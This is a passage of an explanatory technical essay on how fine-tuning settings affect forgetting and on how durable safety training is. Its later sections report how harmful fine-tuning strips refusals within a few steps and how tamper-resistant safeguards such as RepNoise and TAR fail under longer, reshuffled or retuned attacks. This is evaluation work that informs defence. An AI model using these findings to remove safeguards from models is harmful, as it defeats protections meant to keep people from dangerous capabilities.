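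Lambert classes this tendency as implicit regularization, but it comes from the sampling and would exist even in a long run at a high learning rate. It is also limited, because if C were the only acceptable answer, every successful method would have to move the model 4.61 away, and reinforcement learning could do so only after the model produced C by chance.

### A weaker correlation in a broader study

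*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. The experiments used four Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights and three new tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Ordinary SFT trained on correct answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama model, while "Self-SFT" trained on correct answers that the starting model generated before training. Training Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with ordinary SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. These GRPO runs included a small KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

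KL divergence was a much poorer guide here. Its correlation with the loss on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27 percent of the variation. In the two smaller models, for which the paper reports both quantities, GRPO had lower divergence and less forgetting than either form of SFT on all three tasks. In other comparisons, lower divergence sometimes came with more forgetting. On MMLU, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points at a divergence of 39.3 under Self-SFT, but 28.9 points at 48.4 under ordinary SFT. Divergence was an even poorer guide across tasks. GRPO on Countdown reached a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing, while SFT on instruction following reached 61.1 and lost 26.2 points.

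The studies' designs explain some of this. The 96 percent fit came from one small network and one task, with hundreds of runs that differed mainly in method and settings. Chen and colleagues pooled different models and tasks, used few settings per method, and estimated each divergence from 100 examples. KL divergence could rank runs well within one model and task but fail to do so across different models and tasks, so a level of divergence that is safe on one task may not be safe on another.

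Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report that their reinforcement learning model kept more of its earlier ability than their SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. This is not a direct counterexample to the prediction in *RL's Razor*, which concerns divergence on the new task, because they measured divergence on the old tasks and started reinforcement learning from the SFT model.

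Self-SFT's severe forgetting is harder to explain. In the example with A, B and C, a single round of training on the model's own correct answers already gives the nearest solution, and Self-SFT does roughly that. When Chen and colleagues had the model generate fresh answers at the start of each epoch, it matched ordinary SFT's accuracy with little or no forgetting. One possible reason for the difference is that Self-SFT trained twice on at most five answers per prompt. Repeated training on a few samples pushes the model toward those particular answers rather than toward the distribution they came from, and a high learning rate would push it harder.

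### Whether the comparisons matched training settings

Neither study paired its runs by learning rate and step count. Shenfeld and colleagues tried rates from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for reinforcement learning. Exact pairing might not have made the comparison fairer, since a GRPO step and an SFT step contain different amounts of information. Comparing each method's best trade-offs is reasonable, provided the search includes settings that suit SFT.

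The other study has a larger gap. Its appendix lists one learning rate per model, 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8-billion-weight Llama. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) report in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that the released SFT script used 5 × 10⁻⁵. They reran the experiments with that rate for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for GRPO. Chen and colleagues' simulation, which they used to explain their results, has a similar mismatch. It models old and new behavior as two separate clusters. The SFT version that forgot had a learning rate of 0.15, against 0.01 for reinforcement learning. At 0.01, SFT did not learn the new behavior within the 1,000 updates allowed.

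Joshi and colleagues then changed only SFT's learning rate and batch size. The table shows the change in points on the new task and then the average change on other tasks.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, new settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
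| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Both SFT columns have the same data and objective, so the difference between them is a serious problem for the claim that data and objective decide how far a model drifts. If KL divergence on the new task does predict forgetting, the new settings must have kept the models much closer to their starting points. KL divergence could still be a good predictor in that case, but the idea that settings hardly matter would be wrong.

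The new settings also raised one estimate of weight movement while lowering another. In three of the four cases, SFT used a fifth of the learning rate and an eighth of the batch size, so it took eight times as many steps. Adding up the learning rates gives a ceiling on weight movement 1.6 times as high as before. The estimate for steps in random directions, which grows with the square root of the number of steps, falls to 0.57 times its earlier value. Anyone who relied on the ceiling in a safety case would have ranked these runs in the wrong order. Joshi and colleagues also measured weight movement directly in their own experiments and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not.

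They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT on the chemistry questions, and it gained 34.6 points on them while losing 1.4 elsewhere. This result is hard to reconcile with the steep trade-off in *RL's Razor*, whose hyperparameter search included similar learning rates and batch sizes. Differences in the training answers or the tests may explain some of the discrepancy.

On-policy data still helped on some tasks. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that is given the correct answer. When forgetting was limited to 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on bar exam questions and SFT gained 7.3. The two methods performed about equally on chemistry and tool use. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, although it too caused severe forgetting at high enough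 rates.

### How data and settings combine

The objective's effect is clearest when it favors keeping the model's old behavior. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had models generate text before fine-tuning, then mixed this text into the training data or penalized changes in the model's predictions on it. This nearly eliminated forgetting, even at high learning rates, as long as the model had spare capacity. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model with one old and one new behavior. In this model, the optimum for SFT on new examples alone gives the old behavior zero weight. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty keeps the old behavior, but the analysis gives it a target that already includes that behavior, which strongly favors this result.

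*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a limit on forgetting per step. The limit is the learning rate, which is a setting, times the square root of the batch's loss, which depends on the data. Suppose a model gives each token of its own answers a probability of 0.8, and each token of someone else's answers a probability of 0.05. The losses are 0.22 and 3.0, so at the same learning rate the limit is about 3.7 times as high for someone else's answers. Dividing the learning rate by 3.7 for those answers would make the two limits equal.

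It is less clear whether a developer can make that cut without hurting performance on the new task. The same paper reports that lowering the learning rate alone left new-task accuracy uncompetitive. Chen and colleagues found the same for Self-SFT at a tenth of their usual rate, even after ten epochs. But Joshi and colleagues lost little or nothing on the new task in three of their four cases, perhaps because they also reduced the batch size.

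## The view that limits on training only postpone change

Joshi and colleagues found settings at which SFT caused little forgetting, but they showed this only for the run lengths they tried. On the third view, this result is weak evidence about longer runs, because a limit that comes from the number of steps disappears with more steps.

In the least-squares example, the short run barely moved the rare feature's weight, but a longer run moves it closer to the same final value. A developer can prevent further change by keeping the model private and not training it again. If the developer publishes the weights, as Meta does with Llama, anyone who downloads them can continue training with a new learning rate and step budget.

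### Safety training in the first few words

The third view is more plausible if safety training has changed the model only slightly, since a short run might then reverse it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The pretrained version, which had no safety training, answered 68.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers began each answer with "I cannot", that share fell to 16.4 percent, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1 percent. The model had presumably learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can make a model look safe by changing little more than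 its opening words.

To see whether real safety training does this, the researchers computed the KL divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained models at each token of a set of harmful answers. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the two models made similar predictions.

Qi, Panda and colleagues trace this shallowness to the training data. People who write example answers for SFT rarely write one that starts harmfully and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces harmful continuations that training could correct. More steps on the same data would probably help little. Training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal extended the divergence further into the answer and made the model more robust to several attacks. The shallowness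 therefore seems to come from the usual data and objective, as the second view would predict, rather than from too few steps.

Fine-tuning can undo shallow safety training within a few steps. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a small set of harmful examples at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent before fine-tuning to 22.4 percent after two steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. If the run used Adam, six steps moved each weight by at most roughly 0.00012, or about 1 percent of a typical weight. If only the learning rate times the number of steps mattered, a tenth of the learning rate would delay the same result until about step 60.

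### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general explanation based on "elasticity", a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behavior when someone fine-tunes it further. The theory treats a model as a compression program, since a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. When a model fits a large pretraining dataset, a small safety dataset and a little new data, adding more new data worsens the fit to each older dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens about 1,000 times as fast. The researchers compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the softer spring further.

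The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets together and that the probabilities in each follow a Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as their main theoretical limitation, but the assumption of joint fitting seems at least as important here. Real training goes through the datasets one after another, and a fine-tuning run usually contains no pretraining text that could pull the model back toward its pretrained behavior. The theorem does not include the learning rate or the number of steps, so it cannot predict how long a reversal would take.

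In their first experiment, they gave pretrained models one epoch of SFT, saved a snapshot after each third of the data and had the snapshots answer new prompts. They then trained earlier snapshots on later ones' answers (forward) and later snapshots on earlier ones' answers (backward). The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The gaps ran from 0.0002 to 0.096, and on the safety dataset they stayed below 0.015 for both Llama 2 models. The two directions also used different texts, and earlier snapshots may write more predictable answers, which would lower the backward loss without any elasticity.

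In the second experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. The drop was steep at first and then leveled off. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. These results are discouraging for developers who hope to make safety last by training on ten times as much of the same data.

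The leveling off does not prove that the models were returning to their pretrained behavior. The last stage of training used unsafe answers, so a model that was only learning to imitate them would produce a similar curve. Fine-tuning on neutral data would better distinguish the two explanations, and in the Alpaca run described earlier, training on ordinary instructions did weaken refusals.

### Safeguards that passed once

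Some researchers try to build safeguards that survive when other people fine-tune the model. RepNoise, from *Representation Noising* (2024), trains a model until its internal representations of harmful questions resemble random noise. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulates short fine-tuning runs and adjusts the model so that those runs fail.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the published tests of both safeguards on the released models, using the original code. The original RepNoise test presented its examples in a fixed order. The researchers shuffled them and ran the test five times at each of three learning rates. At two of those rates, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

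For TAR, they repeated three tests five times each with different random seeds. They measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of biology knowledge relevant to weapons, on which guessing scores 25 percent. The TAR paper had reported no recovery of this knowledge in two of the tests and an accuracy of about 45 percent in the third. In the repeats, the highest accuracy in each test was above 60 percent, close to the model's score before it received the safeguard. The published figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they were genuine but unrepresentative.

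Replacing the projects' own training programs with a widely used one also made the safeguards fail more consistently, and so did changing the learning rate schedule in the tests of TAR. Qi, Wei and colleagues suspect that TAR's apparent strength depended partly on training becoming unstable in its first few steps. If so, the earlier tests counted failed training runs as successes for the safeguard.

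RepNoise's results varied with the random seed in two papers. In *Representation Noising*, the safeguard held for three epochs with one seed but failed within one epoch with another, at the same learning rate. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with another defense, BECON, after 20 epochs. RepNoise's harm scores with three seeds were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON's stayed between 24.6 and 27.5. A comparison using only the first seed would have ranked RepNoise first.

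TAR's developers repeated a 1,000-step test with five different data orders. In every run, the model's loss on the restricted material plateaued for about 500 steps, and after that the runs varied much more. TAR's training had simulated only 64 steps, so the protection lasted well beyond the length it was designed for. But a test that stopped at step 500 would have missed the later variation.

Summaries of such tests can also mislead. The TAR paper's main result was an average over 28 test configurations, although an attacker needs only one that works. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that developers instead state exactly what a safeguard can withstand, as manufacturers do for safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because a burglar may have to leave after 15 minutes, while someone who has downloaded a model has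 no such time limit.

### Harm and capability over a longer run

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens when an attacker keeps training. They surveyed fifteen safeguards and found that each was built on the assumption that the attacker is limited, for example to moving the weights a short distance or training for a few steps. Nothing enforces these limits after release. They then applied six of the safeguards to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and fine-tuned the protected models on harmful examples for 3,375 steps. They did this at three learning rates, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, for 72 runs. Another 12 runs trained the unprotected models in the same way.

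The researchers saved each run at 21 points, spaced closely at first and then further apart. At each point they gave the model 1,000 harmful requests and scored its answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to the person asking. They also measured capability as accuracy on 600 ordinary multiple-choice questions, and plotted both scores against the amount of training. A safeguard that prevents harm should keep the harm curve low throughout, while one that only delays it should make the curve rise later than the unprotected model's. If harm rises as capability falls, the attacker has a damaged model that may be of little use.

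Harm scores were higher at the end of training than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because training on harmful answers should raise the score at least a little, and the smallest increase was only 0.022. The comparison with unprotected models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six protected models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one ended at 0.528. In most runs harm rose within the first epoch, as it did in the unprotected model, so many of the safeguards did little to delay it.

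The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate. Vaccine and VAA are meant to keep a model safe when its weights or internal representations shift, while CTRAP is meant to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general capability.

| Safeguard and model | Final harm score | Capability at release | Final capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
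| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine clearly failed on Llama 2, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. With VAA on Qwen3, capability fell to about the level of guessing on four-option questions, so the attacker gained little. VAA on Zephyr is the best evidence against the third view, because the harm score never exceeded 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. However, the safeguard greatly reduced Zephyr's capability, which was 0.664 in the unprotected model.

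Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that VAA might still fail on Zephyr in a run longer than 3,375 steps. They also used only one seed per run, a serious gap given how much seeds mattered for RepNoise and TAR.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues proposed a rule for judging whether a test of a machine learning system ran long enough, though they had attacks other than fine-tuning in mind. The tester plots the attack's success against its number of iterations and checks that doubling the number does not increase success. They reasoned that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. By the same rule, a tester who judges a safeguard effective after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning should also run 2,000. If the verdict changes, the first result depended on the number of steps.

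Doubling the step count only once can miss effects that appear later. On TAR's plateau, going from 200 steps to 400 would have changed nothing, but going from 500 to 1,000 would have exposed the variation between runs. A curve that covers several doublings is much safer.

The learning rate schedule also affects what counts as doubling. The 3,375-step runs raised the learning rate gradually over their first 337 steps, so by step 104 the learning rates added up to only about 16 times the peak rate, compared with 104 times for a run at the peak rate throughout. The early parts of the curves therefore understate what an attacker could do with a run planned to last 104 steps. Adding steps to the end of a run would also achieve little, because the learning rate has fallen almost to zero by then. A proper doubling needs a new run with a schedule planned for twice the length.

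Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, varied the settings much more widely. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added safeguards, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination, they searched 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, one Qwen3 model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 percent, so its high harm score came from a badly damaged model. Even with the limit, every model reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

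They also compared a weak test with a strong one. The weak test allowed at most 64 steps and used data with only 2 percent harmful examples. A safeguard called Booster, once tuned against the weak test, reduced the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 on that test. Under the strong test, Booster and a version of TAR left harm scores of at least 0.82 on all three models tried. The tests differed in both the number of steps and the share of harmful examples, so the extra steps may not explain the whole difference.

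### Knowledge that is absent and knowledge that is suppressed

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, kept dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 linked to biological threats. The filter removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents and caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. On WMDP-Bio questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, the filtered model scored 34.7 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for an unfiltered one.

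The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. In ten earlier studies they reviewed, the longest runs had lasted between 8 and 3,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, and the researchers estimated that they withstood more than ten times as much of it as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

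A likely explanation is that the later safeguards only suppress knowledge, so fine-tuning has to restore access to it, whereas a filtered model has to learn the material. Qi, Wei and colleagues proposed testing this by fine-tuning on unrelated data, which should not bring back knowledge that is gone. Models protected by RepNoise and TAR largely recovered the restricted abilities under such training, so those safeguards had probably only suppressed the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues did a similar test with Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not improve.

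The shape of the learning curve supports the same conclusion. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), an unlearned model's loss on the restricted subject fell steeply almost at once under fine-tuning, while filtered models' losses fell gradually. For models with 1.8 billion weights, learning the subject after a filter had removed individual tokens from the pretraining data took 13 times as many tokens as recovering it after unlearning. The ratio was only 1.5 when the filter had removed whole documents, which is closer to the method in *Deep Ignorance*. The size of filtering's advantage over unlearning clearly depends on the filter and on how researchers measure recovery.

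A filtered model can still learn the missing subject from enough data, so training length still matters. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not a large amount, and that someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than extra steps. The WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make. The number and quality of an attacker's examples may therefore matter more than the step budget when the model has been filtered.

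Missing information may not fully explain the slower learning either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. After 293 updates, the filtered model had reached 58.5 percent training accuracy and the unfiltered one 68.9 percent. When the researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights in a form that produced the same outputs, it reached 69.3 percent. These runs were short and do not overturn the 10,000-step test, but they show that two models with identical behavior can learn at different speeds under the same settings.

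Other work suggests that developers can make a model more resistant to learning a subject than ignorance alone would make it. *DETER* (2026) combined document filtering with active suppression of a subject during pretraining, and adding suppression more than doubled the difficulty of training the subject back in. Any such method still has to identify the right text, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes getting good labels at pretraining scale as a critical challenge. Filtered models can also still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt.

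Filtering seems much less useful against harmful inclinations. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with 1.7 billion weights whose pretraining data had excluded toxic and harmful text. These models were only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and they were more vulnerable to harmful examples in the prompt. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which requires no special knowledge. A model that can follow ordinary instructions can already do most of what following harmful ones requires. The third view is therefore strongest for refusals, because developers may have no comparable way to keep a model from learning to comply.

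## Whether a lower learning rate gives a different model or only a slower one

If a low learning rate only delays change, a slow run should eventually produce the same model as a fast one. To test this, it is fairer to compare the two runs at the same training loss. Comparing them after the same number of steps cannot settle the question, because the slow run has made less progress.

In least squares with plain gradient descent, lowering the learning rate does little more than slow training. With a curvature of 1, ten steps at a rate of 0.1 leave 35 percent of the needed change undone, and a hundred steps at 0.01 leave 37 percent. In language models, a lower rate does more than slow training, at least at the learning rates developers commonly use.

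### Forgetting at equal training loss

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. They trained on the preferred answers in Anthropic HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant. They tried a range of learning rates and held each one constant after 20 warmup steps, so that the schedule could not affect the comparison. Each run continued until the loss on held-out examples stopped improving, or for 30,000 steps. They measured general ability as the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

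All four models lost some general ability. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates had lost more of it, so runs with the same training loss had produced different models.

The results were similar on a second dataset, Tülu 3, except that most of the forgetting happened at the very start of training. General ability then stayed level while the loss kept falling, so stopping a run with a high learning rate early would have prevented little of the forgetting. Joshi and colleagues also saw severe forgetting begin early in training, and argue that training for fewer epochs would not have prevented it.

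To see what had changed inside the models, Rofin and colleagues fed the starting and fine-tuned models the same text and recorded their internal activations at a given layer. For each model, they found the few directions along which the activations varied most. They computed the principal angles between the two sets of directions, which measure how far one set has rotated from the other. The mean angle is zero for identical models. If each set has two directions, and the models share one but differ by 60 degrees in the other, the mean angle is 30 degrees.

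At equal training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles. In Gemma 3, the researchers also measured drift with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that are easier to interpret. These measurements agreed almost perfectly with the angles.

Rofin and colleagues argue that the size of the weight updates cannot trivially explain the gap, because all the runs made the same progress on the training objective. But runs can reach the same loss while moving their weights different distances, and the high-rate runs may simply have moved farther. That would make the result less surprising, but no less important. The runs also used constant learning rates. At a high constant rate the weights never settle, so some of the forgetting might disappear if the developer lowered the rate toward the end, as most do.

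### Why larger steps cause more drift for the same progress

Most of the difference in angle arose early, so the researchers examined the first 100 steps. For each step, they evaluated the model at several points between its old and new weights. On average, the loss fell quickly at first and then flattened, while the angle grew at a nearly constant rate. The last part of a large step therefore causes about as much drift as the first part but reduces the loss less.

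Suppose a step of size α reduces the loss by α − α²/2 and adds α to the drift. If every step starts from a similar position and the drift accumulates, the totals are:

| Step size | Loss reduction per step | Steps for a total reduction of 9 | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.0198 | 455 | 9.1 |

Cutting the step size from 1 to 0.2 nearly halves the drift and takes about three times as many steps. Cutting it from 0.2 to 0.02 takes nine times as many steps but reduces the drift by only 9 percent. The drift never falls below 9, however small the steps become.

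Marek and colleagues saw the same leveling off in real training. They pretrained models with 6 million weights on English text and fine-tuned them on Spanish at different learning rates, stopping each run at the same Spanish loss. Lower rates preserved more English, with diminishing returns. At the lowest rates, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed to reach that loss and preserved no more English.

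Lowering the learning rate can therefore change the resulting model over part of the range, but below that it only slows training. The models in this experiment were tiny, so the learning rate at which the benefit ended is weak evidence of where it would end in a large model.

### A small network that forgets at high rates

For the linear models discussed earlier, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights, whatever the learning rate, provided training is stable. Rofin and colleagues studied a "diagonal network", which differs from these models only in that each weight w is the product u × v, and training adjusts u and v separately.

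The network had 100 weights, one per feature. The pretrained network used features 23 to 66, and the new task needed features 0 to 45. There were fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The researchers trained the network to nearly zero loss at both a low and a high learning rate. The low-rate runs stayed closer to the pretrained features. The high-rate runs lost much of the weight on features 46 to 66, which the new task did not need.

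A little algebra shows how the learning rate can matter here. Let η be the learning rate and g the gradient of the loss with respect to w. One step changes u to u − ηgv and v to v − ηgu, which gives:

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (u² − v²)

In the change to u² − v² at each step, the terms proportional to η cancel and only the η² term remains, so this difference hardly changes with extremely small steps but shrinks with larger ones. If g stays at 1, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 leave 37 percent of the difference, while 1,000 steps at 0.01 leave 90 percent, even though the learning rate times the number of steps is 10 in both cases.

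This quantity reflects how large the network's weights were at the start. Rofin and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Even and colleagues (2023) that large steps have an effect similar to starting with smaller weights. A network that starts with small weights tends to keep only the features its current task needs. The example is very different from a transformer trained with Adam, but it shows that the learning rate can affect which solution training finds even in a two-layer network.

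### Sharpness and the stability threshold

The effect of a learning rate also depends on the model's sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction. As in least squares, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the remaining gap in that direction by 1 − ηλ, where λ is now the sharpness. Training is stable only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the sharpness must be below 2/η, which is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1. At a sharpness of 19, the factor is −0.9 and the weights overshoot by less each step until they settle, but at 21 it is −1.1 and each overshoot is larger than the last.

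Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that when gradient descent trains a neural network, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then fluctuates there. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this threshold from 20 to 200, so the model can become much sharper. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so a finished model may be sharper than an earlier checkpoint, and the same fine-tuning run may disturb it more. There is no proof that language models follow this pattern. Their training differs from plain gradient descent because Adam rescales gradients, batches are random, and pretraining usually uses each example only once.

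The idea could explain a puzzling result in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025). After instruction tuning, the version of OLMo 1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining". Longer pretraining improved the base model but also made it more sensitive to later changes in its weights.

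Rofin and colleagues looked for rising sharpness in five pretrained language models. Calculating exact sharpness takes too much compute at this scale, so they added a little random noise to the weights and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. Sharpness rose over pretraining. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall.

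The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining for 500 steps each. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints forgot more. For SmolLM3, forgetting and the principal angles jumped when the pretraining learning rate began to fall. In a separate test on OLMo, moving to a later checkpoint had the same effect on each step as raising the learning rate.

Their one direct test of the cause did not work. They resumed SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in the two runs and may have fallen slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that the different pretraining data affected the result, and they do not claim to have shown causation. Marek and colleagues provide better causal evidence, though only in their tiny models. They varied the pretraining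 rate while holding the final pretraining loss fixed, and models pretrained at higher rates forgot less during fine-tuning.

Limited capacity is a competing explanation. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6-million-weight model on about 17,000 tokens per weight and found that it could not learn more Spanish without losing English, even with a penalty that discouraged changes to its old predictions, while a model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could. The longer-trained OLMo 1B saw about 3,000 tokens per weight, so capacity may have played some part there. Capacity is a less natural explanation for SmolLM3's sudden jump, since tokens per weight rise gradually. However, pretraining loss often falls quickly when the learning rate is lowered, so the model may also be storing more information then.

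Under either explanation, a learning rate that is harmless when fine-tuning one checkpoint may be harmful for a later checkpoint of the same model.

### A learning rate that follows the loss

If early steps do much of the damage, a developer could make those steps smaller and speed up later. This is roughly what FINCH does, a schedule introduced in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. It rests on the limit on forgetting per step mentioned earlier, which in full is:

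increase in old-task loss ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

Here L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The proof has two main parts:

- **From weights to forgetting.** A plain gradient step moves the weights by η times the length of the gradient. If the network is smooth enough, the log-probability of any old answer can change by at most a constant times that distance, plus a constant times its square.
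- **From loss to gradient.** The gradient depends on the difference between the model's probabilities and the target probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this difference to at most √(2L). The gradient is therefore at most a constant times √L.

Substituting the second limit into the first gives the formula.

FINCH sets the learning rate η to κ/√L, where L is the batch's loss and κ is a number the developer chooses, so η√L stays constant. With κ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, a loss of 4 gives a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a loss of 1 gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, and η√L is 2 × 10⁻⁵ in both cases. At a fixed rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, η√L would be twice as large for the batch with a loss of 4 as for the batch with a loss of 1.

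FINCH uses a running average of the loss, which gives each new batch a weight of only 10 percent. If the average is 1 and the next batch has a loss of 4, the average rises to 1.3 and the learning rate falls only to about 1.75 × 10⁻⁵. The learning rate therefore depends mostly on the stage of training and hardly at all on individual difficult batches. It starts low and rises as the model learns, up to a cap of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

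The theory only loosely justifies this schedule. For a single token with one correct answer, raising the loss from 1 to 4 increases the difference in probabilities by a factor of 1.55 rather than 2, because the difference has a fixed maximum. More seriously, the proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, where a small gradient doesn't necessarily produce a small step. Consistent with this, clipping gradients at a hundredth of the usual threshold reduced forgetting in Qwen3-4B only from 9.6 points to 8.3.

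The bound is also less informative about the value of small steps than it first appears. Over T steps, the sum of the leading terms is proportional to Tκ. Halving κ and doubling T leaves this sum unchanged, as expected if a low rate only slowed training. The sum of the remaining terms is proportional to Tκ², so the same change halves it.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, derive a bound with a similar structure. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, forgetting is at most k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ, where λ is the size of each step measured in the model's output probabilities. Smaller steps reduce the second term but not the first, much as the drift in the table above never fell below 9. This agrees with what Rofin and colleagues measured, although a lower upper bound does not guarantee less forgetting.

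The FINCH paper objects that this derivation uses an approximation whose errors build up over the extra steps a low rate requires. The objection seems too strong. The error in each step is proportional to the KL divergence the step causes, which for small steps falls to about a quarter when the step size is halved. The number of steps only doubles, so the accumulated error should halve.

### Small fixed rates that learn enough and small fixed rates that do not

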